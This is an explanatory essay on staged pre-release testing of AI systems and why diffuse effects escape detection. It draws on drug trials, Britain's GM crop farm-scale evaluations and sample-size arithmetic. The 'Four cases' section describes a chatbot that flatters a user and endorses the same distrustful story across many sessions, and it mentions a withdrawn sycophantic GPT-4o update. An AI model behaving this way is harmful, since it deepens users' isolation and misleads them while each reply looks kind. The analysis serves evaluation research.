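# Staged testing before release and what it can show about AI systems with diffuse effects

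## Staged testing, diffuse effects and what it means to understand a system

Staged testing means trying out a new product in a fixed series of steps, each with more people or more realistic conditions than the last. Drug makers have worked this way for decades, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted parts of the method. It works well when a small trial can reveal a product's faults. Chatbots are harder to assess this way, because a company can test one for weeks, find nothing alarming, and still not know how a year of use by millions of people will affect them or the schools and workplaces around them.

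*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often give independent evaluators only days to test a new model for dangerous abilities, though the time ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time would let evaluators design their own tests, repeat them and fix their mistakes, but even a month would be too short to observe effects that take a year to appear. Some effects may also be too slight for any one user to notice but large when added up across all users. OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

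### Stages and gates

A stage is one step in the testing sequence, and a gate is the decision point between two stages, with conditions that the product must meet before testing continues. Some of the clearest descriptions come from medical AI. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a proposed design for software that helps radiologists write their reports, orders its stages by how close the software comes to patients. Developers first test it offline on past cases. They then run it in "shadow mode" on a hospital's live systems, where no clinician sees the output, so it cannot influence anyone's care. The software later enters routine use in a few selected workflows and then more widely, with continued monitoring.

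*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), another proposal for hospital software, requires each move to a new phase to have acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a rollback procedure, and a written record of unresolved risks. Fixing the criteria in advance matters because people who have spent a year building something will find it easy to regard whatever score it gets as good enough. The proposal also warns that success in silent running does not by itself justify live use. Silent running can show whether the software is fast enough and receives the data it needs, but it yields no evidence about how doctors respond to the advice, because nobody acts on the output.

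Each stage of testing limits damage, since a fault found early hurts few people, and produces knowledge for the people who decide whether to go on to the next stage. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, give examples from older fields. Regulators require staged pre-clinical testing of drugs to spare vulnerable patients, and engineers test aircraft in simulation partly to understand how they perform. Limiting damage and producing knowledge are in some tension, because a small stage limits damage by keeping the number of users low, and this means it reveals little about effects that only appear when many people use the product.

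Passing a gate also does not prove that anyone has learnt what using the product causes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Of these, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search relied on a trials registry and a database of publications, so it may have missed some studies, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall finding. Devices are often cleared because they are similar to ones already on the market, so a maker can obtain clearance without finding out what happens to patients.

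### Diffuse effects

A diffuse effect is one that spreads over many people or a long time, so that no single case shows it clearly. Its opposite is a concentrated harm, which occurs as a recognisable event that investigators can count and trace. Five properties contribute to making an effect diffuse, and an effect can have any of them without the rest:

1. It is small for each person.
2. It reaches many people.
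3. It comes late, perhaps months or years after the use that brought it about.
4. It has other causes besides the AI system.
5. It arises through interaction between people, when one person's use changes what happens to others.

These features cause different problems for a test. Small effects require many participants to detect, and late effects appear after the study ends. When an outcome has other possible causes, researchers need to compare users with similar people who did not use the system. That comparison fails when people interact, because the system also affects people who never used it. Wide reach, by contrast, makes an effect important even when no individual user would think it worth reporting.

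Reach and interaction are the easiest of the five to confuse. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes individual harms that simply add up from collective harms that exceed their sum. If a chatbot wastes ten minutes of each of a million people's time, the total loss is ten million minutes. Biased hiring can cause the second kind of harm. An applicant rejected by one biased employer can try another, but if most employers rely on the same biased model, the applicant has few others to try. *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that interactions between AI systems can produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict by examining one model.

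Both papers are partly about systemic risk, the risk that a whole system breaks down, which is a separate idea from diffuse effects. The financial crisis of 2008 was systemic, and everyone saw it. A market crash set off by AI agents would also arise through interaction, but people could date it and see it in market prices.

### Why such effects are hard to see

Much writing on AI risk has focused on single catastrophic events. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh contrasts this "decisive" kind of risk with an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh was writing about the future of humanity, but the contrast also holds for ordinary harms, which matter even if they never reach a threshold. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply the contrast to everyday use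 of chatbots and give three reasons why accumulating harms escape notice.

Diffuse effects are hard to test for partly because no single event stands out. A reviewer can inspect a dangerous answer, but has nothing comparable to inspect when a user slowly loses confidence or becomes more reluctant to consider other views. A reply that contributes to such a change may look kind and sensible on its own.

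The causes of these effects are also uncertain. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both may be true. Li and colleagues point out that the order of events cannot settle this, and that researchers need suitable comparisons and repeated observations.

Measurement is also difficult because users can respond differently. In a 2020 study that Li and colleagues cite, Beyens and colleagues examined social media use and momentary well-being among adolescents. Heavier use was associated with feeling better in some and worse in others, while the rest showed little or no link. An average over such a group can hide the people who fare badly. But a researcher who splits the group up afterwards and looks at enough subgroups will by chance find one that seems harmed.

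One fair worry is that people could blame anything for a harm that has no event, no clear cause and no common pattern. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no measurements showing that chatbots do this sort of damage. They respond that anyone who suspects such a harm must name the adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to AI use. A change in a user is not in itself a harm. For example, De Freitas and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that AI companions momentarily reduced loneliness across a week of use. The account is therefore best read as a claim about what ordinary tests would miss, including slow benefits as well as slow harms.

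### Four cases

If a model gives a would-be attacker real help with a weapon, the resulting harm may have several of the five properties, since the attack could come much later, it could hurt many people, and the attacker's own intentions are another cause. The harm is still concentrated, because one attack is enough to show it. Investigators can work back from the attack, and testers can look for the dangerous answer before release by asking the model for it.

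Suppose a coding assistant deletes a user's files once in a million sessions. Testers who run ten thousand sessions have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this happen. After release, at ten million sessions a day, it would happen about ten times a day, and the company could count the failures because each one leaves a log and an angry customer. Medicine has close parallels. Weidinger and colleagues recount how reports to an American incident database helped researchers discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, after which officials issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most at risk.

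Li and colleagues imagine a person who keeps asking a flattering chatbot whether some disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the chatbot keeps endorsing the same story and learns which explanations the person accepts. Any resulting harm would be diffuse because it accumulates across sessions, even with only one user. Flattery can be crude enough to show in single replies, as it was in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in 2025, but checking replies one at a time would miss the slow version.

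An effect can also be diffuse because it arises from interaction, as with application letters. One applicant who writes with a chatbot gets a better letter and perhaps an interview. Once most applicants do the same, employers can no longer learn much about an applicant from a good letter, and careful writers lose an advantage they used to have. This harm can't be seen in any individual letter. A trial that gave the chatbot to a few applicants would correctly show that it helped them, but the result would be a poor guide to what happens when everyone has one.

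| Case | Small per person | Reaches many people | Delayed | Other causes | Interaction between people | Does one case show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | No | Possibly, in one event | Possibly | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Rare file deletion | No | No | No | Seldom | No | Yes |
| Flattering chatbot | At each step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Letters lose their value | Usually | Yes | Only until use is common | Yes | Yes | No |

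The cases also show the differences between three terms that people often use interchangeably. "Rare" describes how often something happens, "hard to measure" describes the available instruments, and "diffuse" describes how an effect is distributed. Whether a model would help a novice build a weapon is hard to measure, because nobody can run the real experiment, but the harm would not be diffuse. If a redesign keeps the average user talking to a chatbot for one extra minute a day, the effect is diffuse, because one minute is too small to notice amid the normal variation in anyone's week. But the company can easily measure it by giving the redesign to a random half of its users and comparing the logs.

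### Three senses of understanding

People who say that a company should understand its system before releasing it may mean any of three things.

Predictive understanding is the ability to say in advance, with known accuracy, what a system will do or what will happen when people use it. Causal understanding is knowing what would change if somebody intervened. A study by Fang and colleagues, which Li and colleagues discuss, shows that we can have some predictive understanding without causal understanding. The researchers followed people through four weeks of chatbot use and assigned them to different modes and types of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the outcomes measured, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. Someone who knows how much a person uses a chatbot can therefore make a somewhat better guess at how that person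 is doing, but can't conclude that using it less would help, because the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, and people who were already struggling may have used it more.

Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of the internal workings that produce a system's behaviour. Engineers would have some if they found the signals inside a model that lead it to agree with whatever the user believes, turned those signals down, and saw the agreement fall. People can have causal understanding without mechanistic understanding. For some seventy years, doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain but not how, until John Vane worked out the mechanism in 1971.

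Diffuse effects add a further complication because much of what needs understanding lies outside the model. A complete account of the computations inside a chatbot would contain nothing about how employers read letters. Weidinger and colleagues recommend a behavioural approach that treats AI systems as black boxes and studies how they perform in real settings, and their example of misinformation suggests why. Evaluators can check whether a statement is true from the model's output alone, but they need studies with people to learn whether people believe it, and they have to study the wider system around the model to learn how it spreads. Mechanistic work may well help with the output, and it could explain why a model flatters, but it is a less obvious way to study belief or spread. It also would not reveal much about how months of personal conversation with a chatbot affect someone. Weidinger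 and colleagues want more long-term studies of those risks than researchers have so far published.

Specialists have recognised the difficulty without resolving it. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore. The consensus agenda for AI safety research that came out of the meeting recommends field tests that start small and controlled and gradually widen into real-world settings, as drug trials do. It names effects on mental health as one subject for such trials. The chapter that recommends them also calls the downstream consequences of AI "diffuse and systemic", and therefore fundamentally hard to characterise with confidence. Even so, a trial that widened from hundreds of users to thousands over several months might well detect a change in mood or dependence. But most drug trials compare patients who take a drug with patients who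 do not, and assume that one patient's pill does not affect the other patients. That assumption does not hold for applicants for the same job or pupils in the same class, because one person's use of AI can affect the others.

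## The record of staged testing in medicine and agriculture

Drug regulators have more experience with staged testing than anyone else, and researchers have followed enough drugs after approval to show what the method finds and what it misses. In agriculture, British ecologists began testing around 2000 whether certain genetically modified (GM) crops would gradually reduce the wildlife on farmland, before farmers could grow the crops commercially. Such an effect would be diffuse, and few people have tried to test one in advance on anything like the same scale.

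### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Researchers first test a drug in cells and animals, before any person takes it, to learn whether it does anything useful in a living body and at what dose it becomes poisonous. These tests cannot show whether people will respond as the animals did. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in rats, mice and other small animals. One study in five led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose later history they could classify, three won approval as the first drug of their kind for the injury studied in the animals, and 15 definitively failed in human trials. Animal results may carry over to people unusually poorly in acute injury, and most of the animal studies did not describe how they randomised. The review also measured benefit, whereas much animal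 testing is meant to protect volunteers from toxic drugs.

In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to people for the first time, usually 20 to 100 of them and often healthy volunteers. This shows how the body absorbs and clears the drug and how much people can tolerate. It provides little evidence of whether the drug works, since healthy volunteers don't have the disease it is meant to treat.

In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take the drug, and researchers look for early signs of benefit and a suitable dose. They often use a quick-to-measure proxy for the outcome that matters, such as tumour size instead of survival. A promising result can easily be luck because the groups are small.

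In phase 3, researchers randomly assign several hundred to a few thousand patients to receive either the drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or an existing treatment. This is the main test of whether the drug does more good than harm. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally wanted at least two such trials. But most trials that support approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Those trials will miss a side effect that takes two years to develop, and will probably miss one that affects one patient in 5,000.

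Approval is a decision and produces no new evidence. Surveillance after approval covers everyone who uses the drug, including people too old or too ill for the trials, and this is how regulators find rare and late harms. But it usually has no comparison group, so it can miss a drug that slightly raises the rate of something common, like heart attacks.

*Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that the FDA required further study after approval for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012. But many of those requirements do not involve following patients. Skydel and colleagues looked at 37 drugs approved in the same years whose makers did not have to run new clinical studies, and found that companies had registered 600 trials of them anyway. Only 12 per cent of the trials tested the drug solely in its original approved use, and about 60 per cent tested it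 in other diseases. Companies have much more reason to look for new markets than to recheck a question the regulator has already settled in their favour.

### Knowing what a drug does without knowing how

None of these stages requires anyone to know how a drug works. Aspirin was one example, and lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is another. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and its American label still lists its mechanism as unknown. Doctors nonetheless know that it lowers the risk of relapse, that poisoning becomes likely not far above its narrow safe range in the blood, and that years of use can damage the kidneys and thyroid. So they test patients' blood at intervals and adjust the dose.

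Doctors cannot reliably predict which patients will respond to lithium, and their knowledge covers only circumstances like those already studied. Someone who knew how lithium works might foresee a bad reaction with a drug that nobody has yet combined with it. Without that knowledge, doctors have to test the combination or wait for cases to appear.

### What came to light after approval

About a third of new drugs need a substantial safety action after they go on sale. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, they counted three withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and 59 safety communications. These affected 71 products, or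 32 per cent. The first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval, long after the typical trial had ended.

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on the strength of a proxy measure and confirm the benefit later. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found that 36 of the 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 (69 per cent) later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not comparable with Downing and colleagues' 32 per cent, because it includes additions to the ordinary warnings section of the label, which 33 of the drugs received. On Downing and colleagues' narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23 per cent) would count, though over a shorter period. Better evidence that faster approval leads to more safety problems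 comes from Downing and colleagues' older sample, where safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval as among the rest.

These are not failure rates, because nearly all the drugs stayed on the market with better instructions. A regulator that never changed a label would probably have stopped looking for problems. Mooghali and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for those analyses where it already had doubts, or the analyses may have revealed harms that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

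Findings about benefit may hold up better. *Analysis of Mandatory Post-Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* (2026) covers 22 studies that measured how well drugs worked in ordinary use, and none of their results differed significantly from those of the phase 3 trials. The 22 studies had no comparison groups, so they are a fairly weak check.

### The heart drugs that improved the wrong thing

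All these counts include only harms that somebody noticed. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how a large harm can go unnoticed. People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, which doctors regarded as a warning of sudden death. Flecainide and encainide suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the FDA approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder and that CAST began two years later.

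The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to receive either that drug or a placebo, so every treated patient had already improved on the proxy measure. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early.

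Deaths are easy to recognise, but no single death here pointed to the drugs. Survivors of heart attacks often die of rhythm problems, and a doctor who lost a patient would naturally blame the disease. The extra deaths had one of the properties that make an effect diffuse, because other causes produce the same outcome. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and further heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so they gave no warning, and only the comparison with a placebo group revealed the harm.

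*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes a dispute over what CAST shows about trusting knowledge of mechanisms. Howick presents the case as evidence that doctors should rely on trials over reasoning from mechanisms. Holman argues that the drug industry's financial interests had distorted the evidence so badly that no such general lesson follows. On either reading, the practical problem was that doctors had accepted a proxy without checking that a drug which changed the proxy would also change the outcome.

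Good trials can also mislead when people apply their results too widely. A trial tests a treatment only in the patients it enrolls, so any conclusion about other patients is an inference. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors went on to apply the CAST result to many kinds of heart disease, although the trial had enrolled only people who had recently had heart attacks.

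### The step-by-step principle for GM organisms

Drug trials look for effects on the person who takes the drug, whereas European regulators of GM organisms had to consider effects on everything around the product. They have required staged testing since 1990. *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe* (Sundaram, Ajioka and Molloy, 2023) traces this rule to that year's directive on deliberate release, which set out a "step-by-step" process in which each stage loosens containment and increases scale. Its 2001 replacement keeps the principle that developers should take the next step only if the assessment of earlier steps indicates that it is safe.

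Staged testing of a GM plant usually starts in the laboratory, for example by feeding insects a large dose of a toxin that the plant produces. It then moves to outdoor tests with some containment, and finally to open field trials. Dolezel, Miklau and colleagues (2017), in *Are Limits of Concern a useful concept*, point out that staged testing is meant both to reduce containment gradually and to build up knowledge along the way.

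They also describe one way the gates can defeat the second purpose. The European Food Safety Authority asks applicants to define "Limits of Concern", the smallest effects that it would regard as large enough to cause harm. A result above the limit leads to further tests. The guidance does not say clearly what follows from a result below it, and a company could reasonably conclude that testing may stop. A clean laboratory result would then end the investigation before any field testing. By contrast, a drug that does well in phase 1 still has to go through phase 3. The difference matters when early tests cannot detect the effect in question, because their clean results are then wrongly taken as reassurance.

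Dolezel and colleagues conclude that small, short field trials cannot reveal effects that depend on how much of the landscape a crop occupies. They recommend using models to scale up what researchers observe in individual fields. Such models may be the only option before approval, but their predictions depend on assumptions that nobody can check until farmers are growing the crop widely.

### The Farm Scale Evaluations

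The British experiment tested beet, maize and oilseed rape that had been genetically modified to survive herbicides that destroy most other plants. A farmer could spray a growing crop and kill nearly everything else in the field. Farmers would welcome this, but weeds feed insects, their seeds feed birds, and farmland wildlife was already in decline. According to the Scottish Crop Research Institute (SCRI), the official conservation body English Nature, the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) and ecologists raised the alarm. They feared that each field would support slightly less wildlife and that the losses would add up, not that the crops would kill birds directly. The government delayed commercial growing until the results were in.

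Researchers split each field in half and sowed one half with a conventional variety and the other with a GM one. The two halves shared the same soil, weather and farmer, which removed much of the variation that complicates ecological studies. Metcalfe, Hassall and colleagues (2019) explain in *The contribution of spatial mass effects to plant diversity in arable fields* that farmers controlled weeds in the conventional half as they normally would. The GM crop was therefore compared with ordinary farming practice. The researchers counted weeds along lines running into the crop, trapped beetles and slugs, and took soil samples before sowing and after harvest. Gray, Ma and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks* how the researchers then kept the soil in a greenhouse for 18 weeks to see what germinated.

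Published counts of the fields differ. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning* gives 266, Metcalfe and colleagues give 296, and *Dedicated biomass crops can enhance biodiversity in the arable landscape* used data from 255. The safest figure is 266, because that paper's counts for the three spring-sown crops match those the team published with its first results. Some later papers probably left out fields with incomplete data.

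Even the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified crops were barely large enough. Rothery (2003), in *Design of the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, calculated that about 60 fields per crop would be enough to detect ecologically important differences. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003), in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations*, compared the plan with 82 similar earlier experiments and found that the spring crops had more than three times as many repetitions as any of them.

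In *Farm-Scale Evaluations of spring-sown genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, Clark, Rothery and Perry (2006) used the results to check the study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Of 531 published analyses, 40 per cent had more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference, and the rest would have missed one that size at least one time in five. With a third fewer fields, only about half as many analyses would have passed the 80 per cent threshold.

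Many studies of GM crops do not report such figures. *A statistical simulation model for field testing of non-target organisms* describes a trial of insect-resistant maize in which researchers found no significant effect on other insects but did not say how large an effect they could have detected. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the maize was harmless or the trial was too small to detect harm.

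The British results differed by crop:

| Crop | Fields | GM half compared with the conventional half |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | Fewer weeds and weed seeds, fewer bees and butterflies |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Fewer weeds and weed seeds, fewer butterflies |
| Maize | 68 | More weeds and weed seeds |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Fewer broad-leaved weeds, more grass weeds |

*Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes* (Hawes, Haughton and colleagues, 2003) reports that numbers in some groups of insects and other invertebrates differed up to tenfold between crops, while GM management changed them less than twofold. A farmer walking the field would not have noticed a change that small. In winter rape, Farmers Weekly's *Final GM crop trial shows wildlife gap* reports three times as many grass weeds in the GM half, because the farmers applied the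 GM crop's herbicide later and it controlled grasses poorly. The extra grass weeds did little to reassure conservationists, since farmland birds depend heavily on the seeds of broad-leaved weeds.

Stackyard (2005) reported that the researchers stressed that the differences came from the herbicides, not from the genetic modification. The experiment therefore tested the crops together with the way they were farmed, and a different farming practice could give a different result. *Management of genetically modified herbicide tolerant sugar beet* (2005) showed that other ways of spraying the same GM beet could leave more weed seed for birds than conventional farming did, with no loss of yield.

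GM maize looked good largely because conventional growers were using atrazine, a very effective triazine weedkiller that the European Union then decided to withdraw, so the conventional half of the experiment now represented a kind of farming that was about to end. Members of the team reanalysed the data in 2004 and concluded that the advantage of GM maize would probably shrink but not disappear. *Invertebrate biodiversity in maize following withdrawal of triazine herbicides* (Brooks, Clark and colleagues, 2005) examined the same question for insects and other invertebrates.

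The trials left several effects untested. Birds range over areas far larger than half a field, so the ecologists did not measure their populations. Instead, they used weed seeds as a proxy for the birds' food supply, and the food supply as a proxy for the birds. A mathematical model had already tried to link weeds, farmers' decisions and bird numbers, but the experiment could not test the link to bird numbers. Each field grew its trial crop for only one season, though the team returned to count weeds afterwards. Because butterflies can fly between the two halves of a field, the design probably understated the effect on them. The trials also could not show what would happen if GM beet covered a whole county.

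Still, the results influenced the British government's decision in March 2004 to oppose growing the GM beet and spring rape as tested and to accept the maize under conditions. Bayer, which made the maize, then abandoned plans to sell it in Britain. People had foreseen a diffuse harm, measured the early steps that could lead to it, and acted before it happened. They could do this because they already had a specific worry and a plausible chain of causes, and knew what to count.

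### Carrying the method over to AI

AI differs from drugs and crops in ways that could undermine the comparison. One is that the product keeps changing. A flecainide tablet contained the same compound in 1989 as in 1985, but a company may update a chatbot every few weeks, so a long trial could finish after the version it tested is no longer in use. Medicine has milder forms of this problem. Makers of flu vaccines change the strains most years without repeating the full trials, because long experience suggests that a new strain made in the same way will behave much like the old one. The FDA also lets makers of AI devices submit a plan of intended changes and the tests each must pass, so they don't have to apply again for every change. These arrangements depend on knowing which changes are minor, and chatbot makers often don't know, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed.

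A chatbot also has no fixed dose, since one person may ask it for a recipe and another may talk to it for three hours a night. Nor is there a single outcome to measure, such as survival in a cancer drug trial. The Farm Scale Evaluations had no fixed dose or single outcome either, but they still produced usable results. Farmers sprayed as they saw fit, and the team measured dozens of kinds of plant and animal. But if 531 analyses each use the customary 5 per cent threshold, about 27 will look significant by chance even if there are no real effects, so single results mean little and researchers have to look for patterns across many. Agreeing on a list of outcomes would also be harder for a chatbot than for a beet field, where ecologists already knew that weeds feed insects.

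The most serious objection is that an advanced AI system could be dangerous before anyone deploys it, as Richard Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023). A regulator who inspects the finished product, as the FDA does with a drug application, would then be too late. Unlike a pill in a warehouse, a model that can write and run code could do damage during its own testing.

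This is a strong argument against copying drug approval but a weaker one against staged testing in general, because the GM rules apply before there is a finished product. European law has regulated contained laboratory work since 1990, under a separate directive with its own safety requirements. An equivalent for AI would require checks before training or internal use as well as before release.

The GM experience also shows that such rules can leave gaps. Sundaram and colleagues describe a sensor for detecting arsenic in well water in Nepal that uses weakened bacteria sealed in a plastic cartridge. The law recognised contained use on defined premises and deliberate release into the environment, and the sensor fitted neither category. They propose replacing this division with degrees of "contained release". AI companies create a similar intermediate case when their staff rely on a new model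 for months before the public can use it.

Developers have taken the drug model furthest in clinical AI. The hospital proposals described earlier begin with past cases and silent running, before any clinician sees the output. The DECIDE-AI guideline, which an international group of researchers published in 2022, covers the next stage, in which a few clinicians start using a system on real patients. This stage roughly corresponds to phases 1 and 2 of drug testing. The guideline recommends that researchers report how clinicians used the advice and what errors occurred, since the effect depends on the doctor as well as the software. An earlier guideline, CONSORT-AI, covers randomised trials and recommends that researchers state which version of the software they tested. Both guidelines cover how to report a study but don't require anyone to run one. Lunde found that few makers of cleared devices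 have run trials on patient outcomes.

The drug model suits these tools fairly well because each has a defined task and a known group of patients. A trial of software that reads scans can show whether it helps radiologists find more tumours this year. The trial would have to run for a very long time to show whether radiologists who train with the software become worse at reading scans without it.

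## How many people and how much time a test needs

Before enrolling anyone, researchers can estimate how many people and how much time a trial needs. Adding participants helps a great deal when an effect is rare or small, but not when it appears late or when one person's use changes what happens to others.

### Harms that testers can count

The easiest case is a harm that testers would recognise and that only the AI system causes. Suppose each user independently has probability p of being harmed. The chance that none of n users is harmed is then (1 − p)^n. If testers see no cases, they can rule out any value of p that would have made that result less than 5 per cent likely, so the upper limit on p is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

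Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a company must see no cases among about 30,000 users to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. If a coding assistant deletes files once in a million sessions, testers would need about 3 million sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications. A surgeon with 50 clean operations can exclude only a complication rate above 6 per cent.

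Drug regulators accept tests too small to rule out rare harms. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) calls for about 1,500 people to have taken a new drug for a long-term, non-life-threatening condition before approval. If none of them suffers a particular harm, its rate is probably below 1 in 500. Testing at that stage is not expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

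One case is also far from enough to estimate the rate. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, the plan for a study of a herbal medicine, calculates that about 3,800 patients would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one adverse reaction if the true rate were 0.079 per cent. The researchers chose to enrol 20,000, which should produce about 16 cases at that rate.

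The rule works only if testers notice every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If testers notice only one case in ten, the limit becomes 30/n, and the company needs 300,000 users instead of 30,000. The limit also applies only to people like those in the test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule works for subgroups too, but is much less reassuring there. If 600 of the 30,000 users are teenagers, the limit for teenagers is 1 in 200.

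The rule stops working when the harm also has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who inhaled a painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, the researchers could have concluded that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected a few cases even without the drug, so they added comparison groups. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) makes the same distinction. If a harm almost never happens spontaneously, a well-documented case is a warning even without a control group. If the harm is already common among the patients, as sudden death was among those given flecainide, researchers need a control group to detect an increase.

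### Small changes in an average

Many of the effects people worry about with chatbots are changes in a score, such as a measure of loneliness, rather than events. To test for such a change, researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, then compare the two groups' average scores. The effect size d is the difference between those averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores ordinarily vary between people.

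With n people in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the averages vary with a standard error of √(2/n), in the same units as d. To pass the customary two-sided 5 per cent test, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which rearranges to:

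n per group = 15.7 / d²

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, rounded the number up to 16 so that statisticians could memorise the formula. For d = 0.3, a modest but noticeable effect, a trial needs about 174 people per group. For d = 0.03 it needs about 17,400, since an effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people. The formula can also give the smallest effect that a trial would probably find, which is about 0.18 with 500 people per group.

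Real trials of AI usually need more people than this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which raises the number of people needed by about 70 per cent. It also warns that people in the control group may use AI anyway. If 40 per cent of them use a similar chatbot, the difference between the groups shrinks to 60 per cent of its true size, and the trial needs 2.8 times as many people.

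Suppose that loneliness scores follow a bell curve and the loneliest 5 per cent of people are in serious difficulty. If a chatbot made everyone lonelier by 0.03 standard deviations, that share would rise to about 5.3 per cent. Among 100 million users, that would be about 300,000 more people in serious difficulty.

Advertisers have struggled with effects even smaller than this. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. To earn a 25 per cent return, a typical retail campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, so the effect size (d) was 0.0047. An experiment with 200,000 people would miss this effect 74 per cent of the time. When it did detect the effect, it would overstate its size by more than half,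 because only an exaggerated estimate would be statistically significant. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), concluded that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks.

Companies cannot get around this by comparing people who saw an ad with people who did not, even with millions of records. Advertisers target likely buyers, and the resulting difference between the groups can be hundreds of times larger than the ad's effect. Comparing heavy and light users of a chatbot has the same problem.

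### A common problem that becomes slightly more common

Suppose that 5 per cent of people develop some problem each year, such as a spell of depression, and that using an AI system raises this to 5.1 per cent. For proportions, Lehr's formula uses p(1 − p) in place of the squared standard deviation, where p is the average of the two rates:

n per group = 15.7 × 0.0505 × 0.9495 / 0.001² ≈ 750,000

The trial would need about 1.5 million people. Among 100 million users, the same increase means 100,000 extra cases a year.

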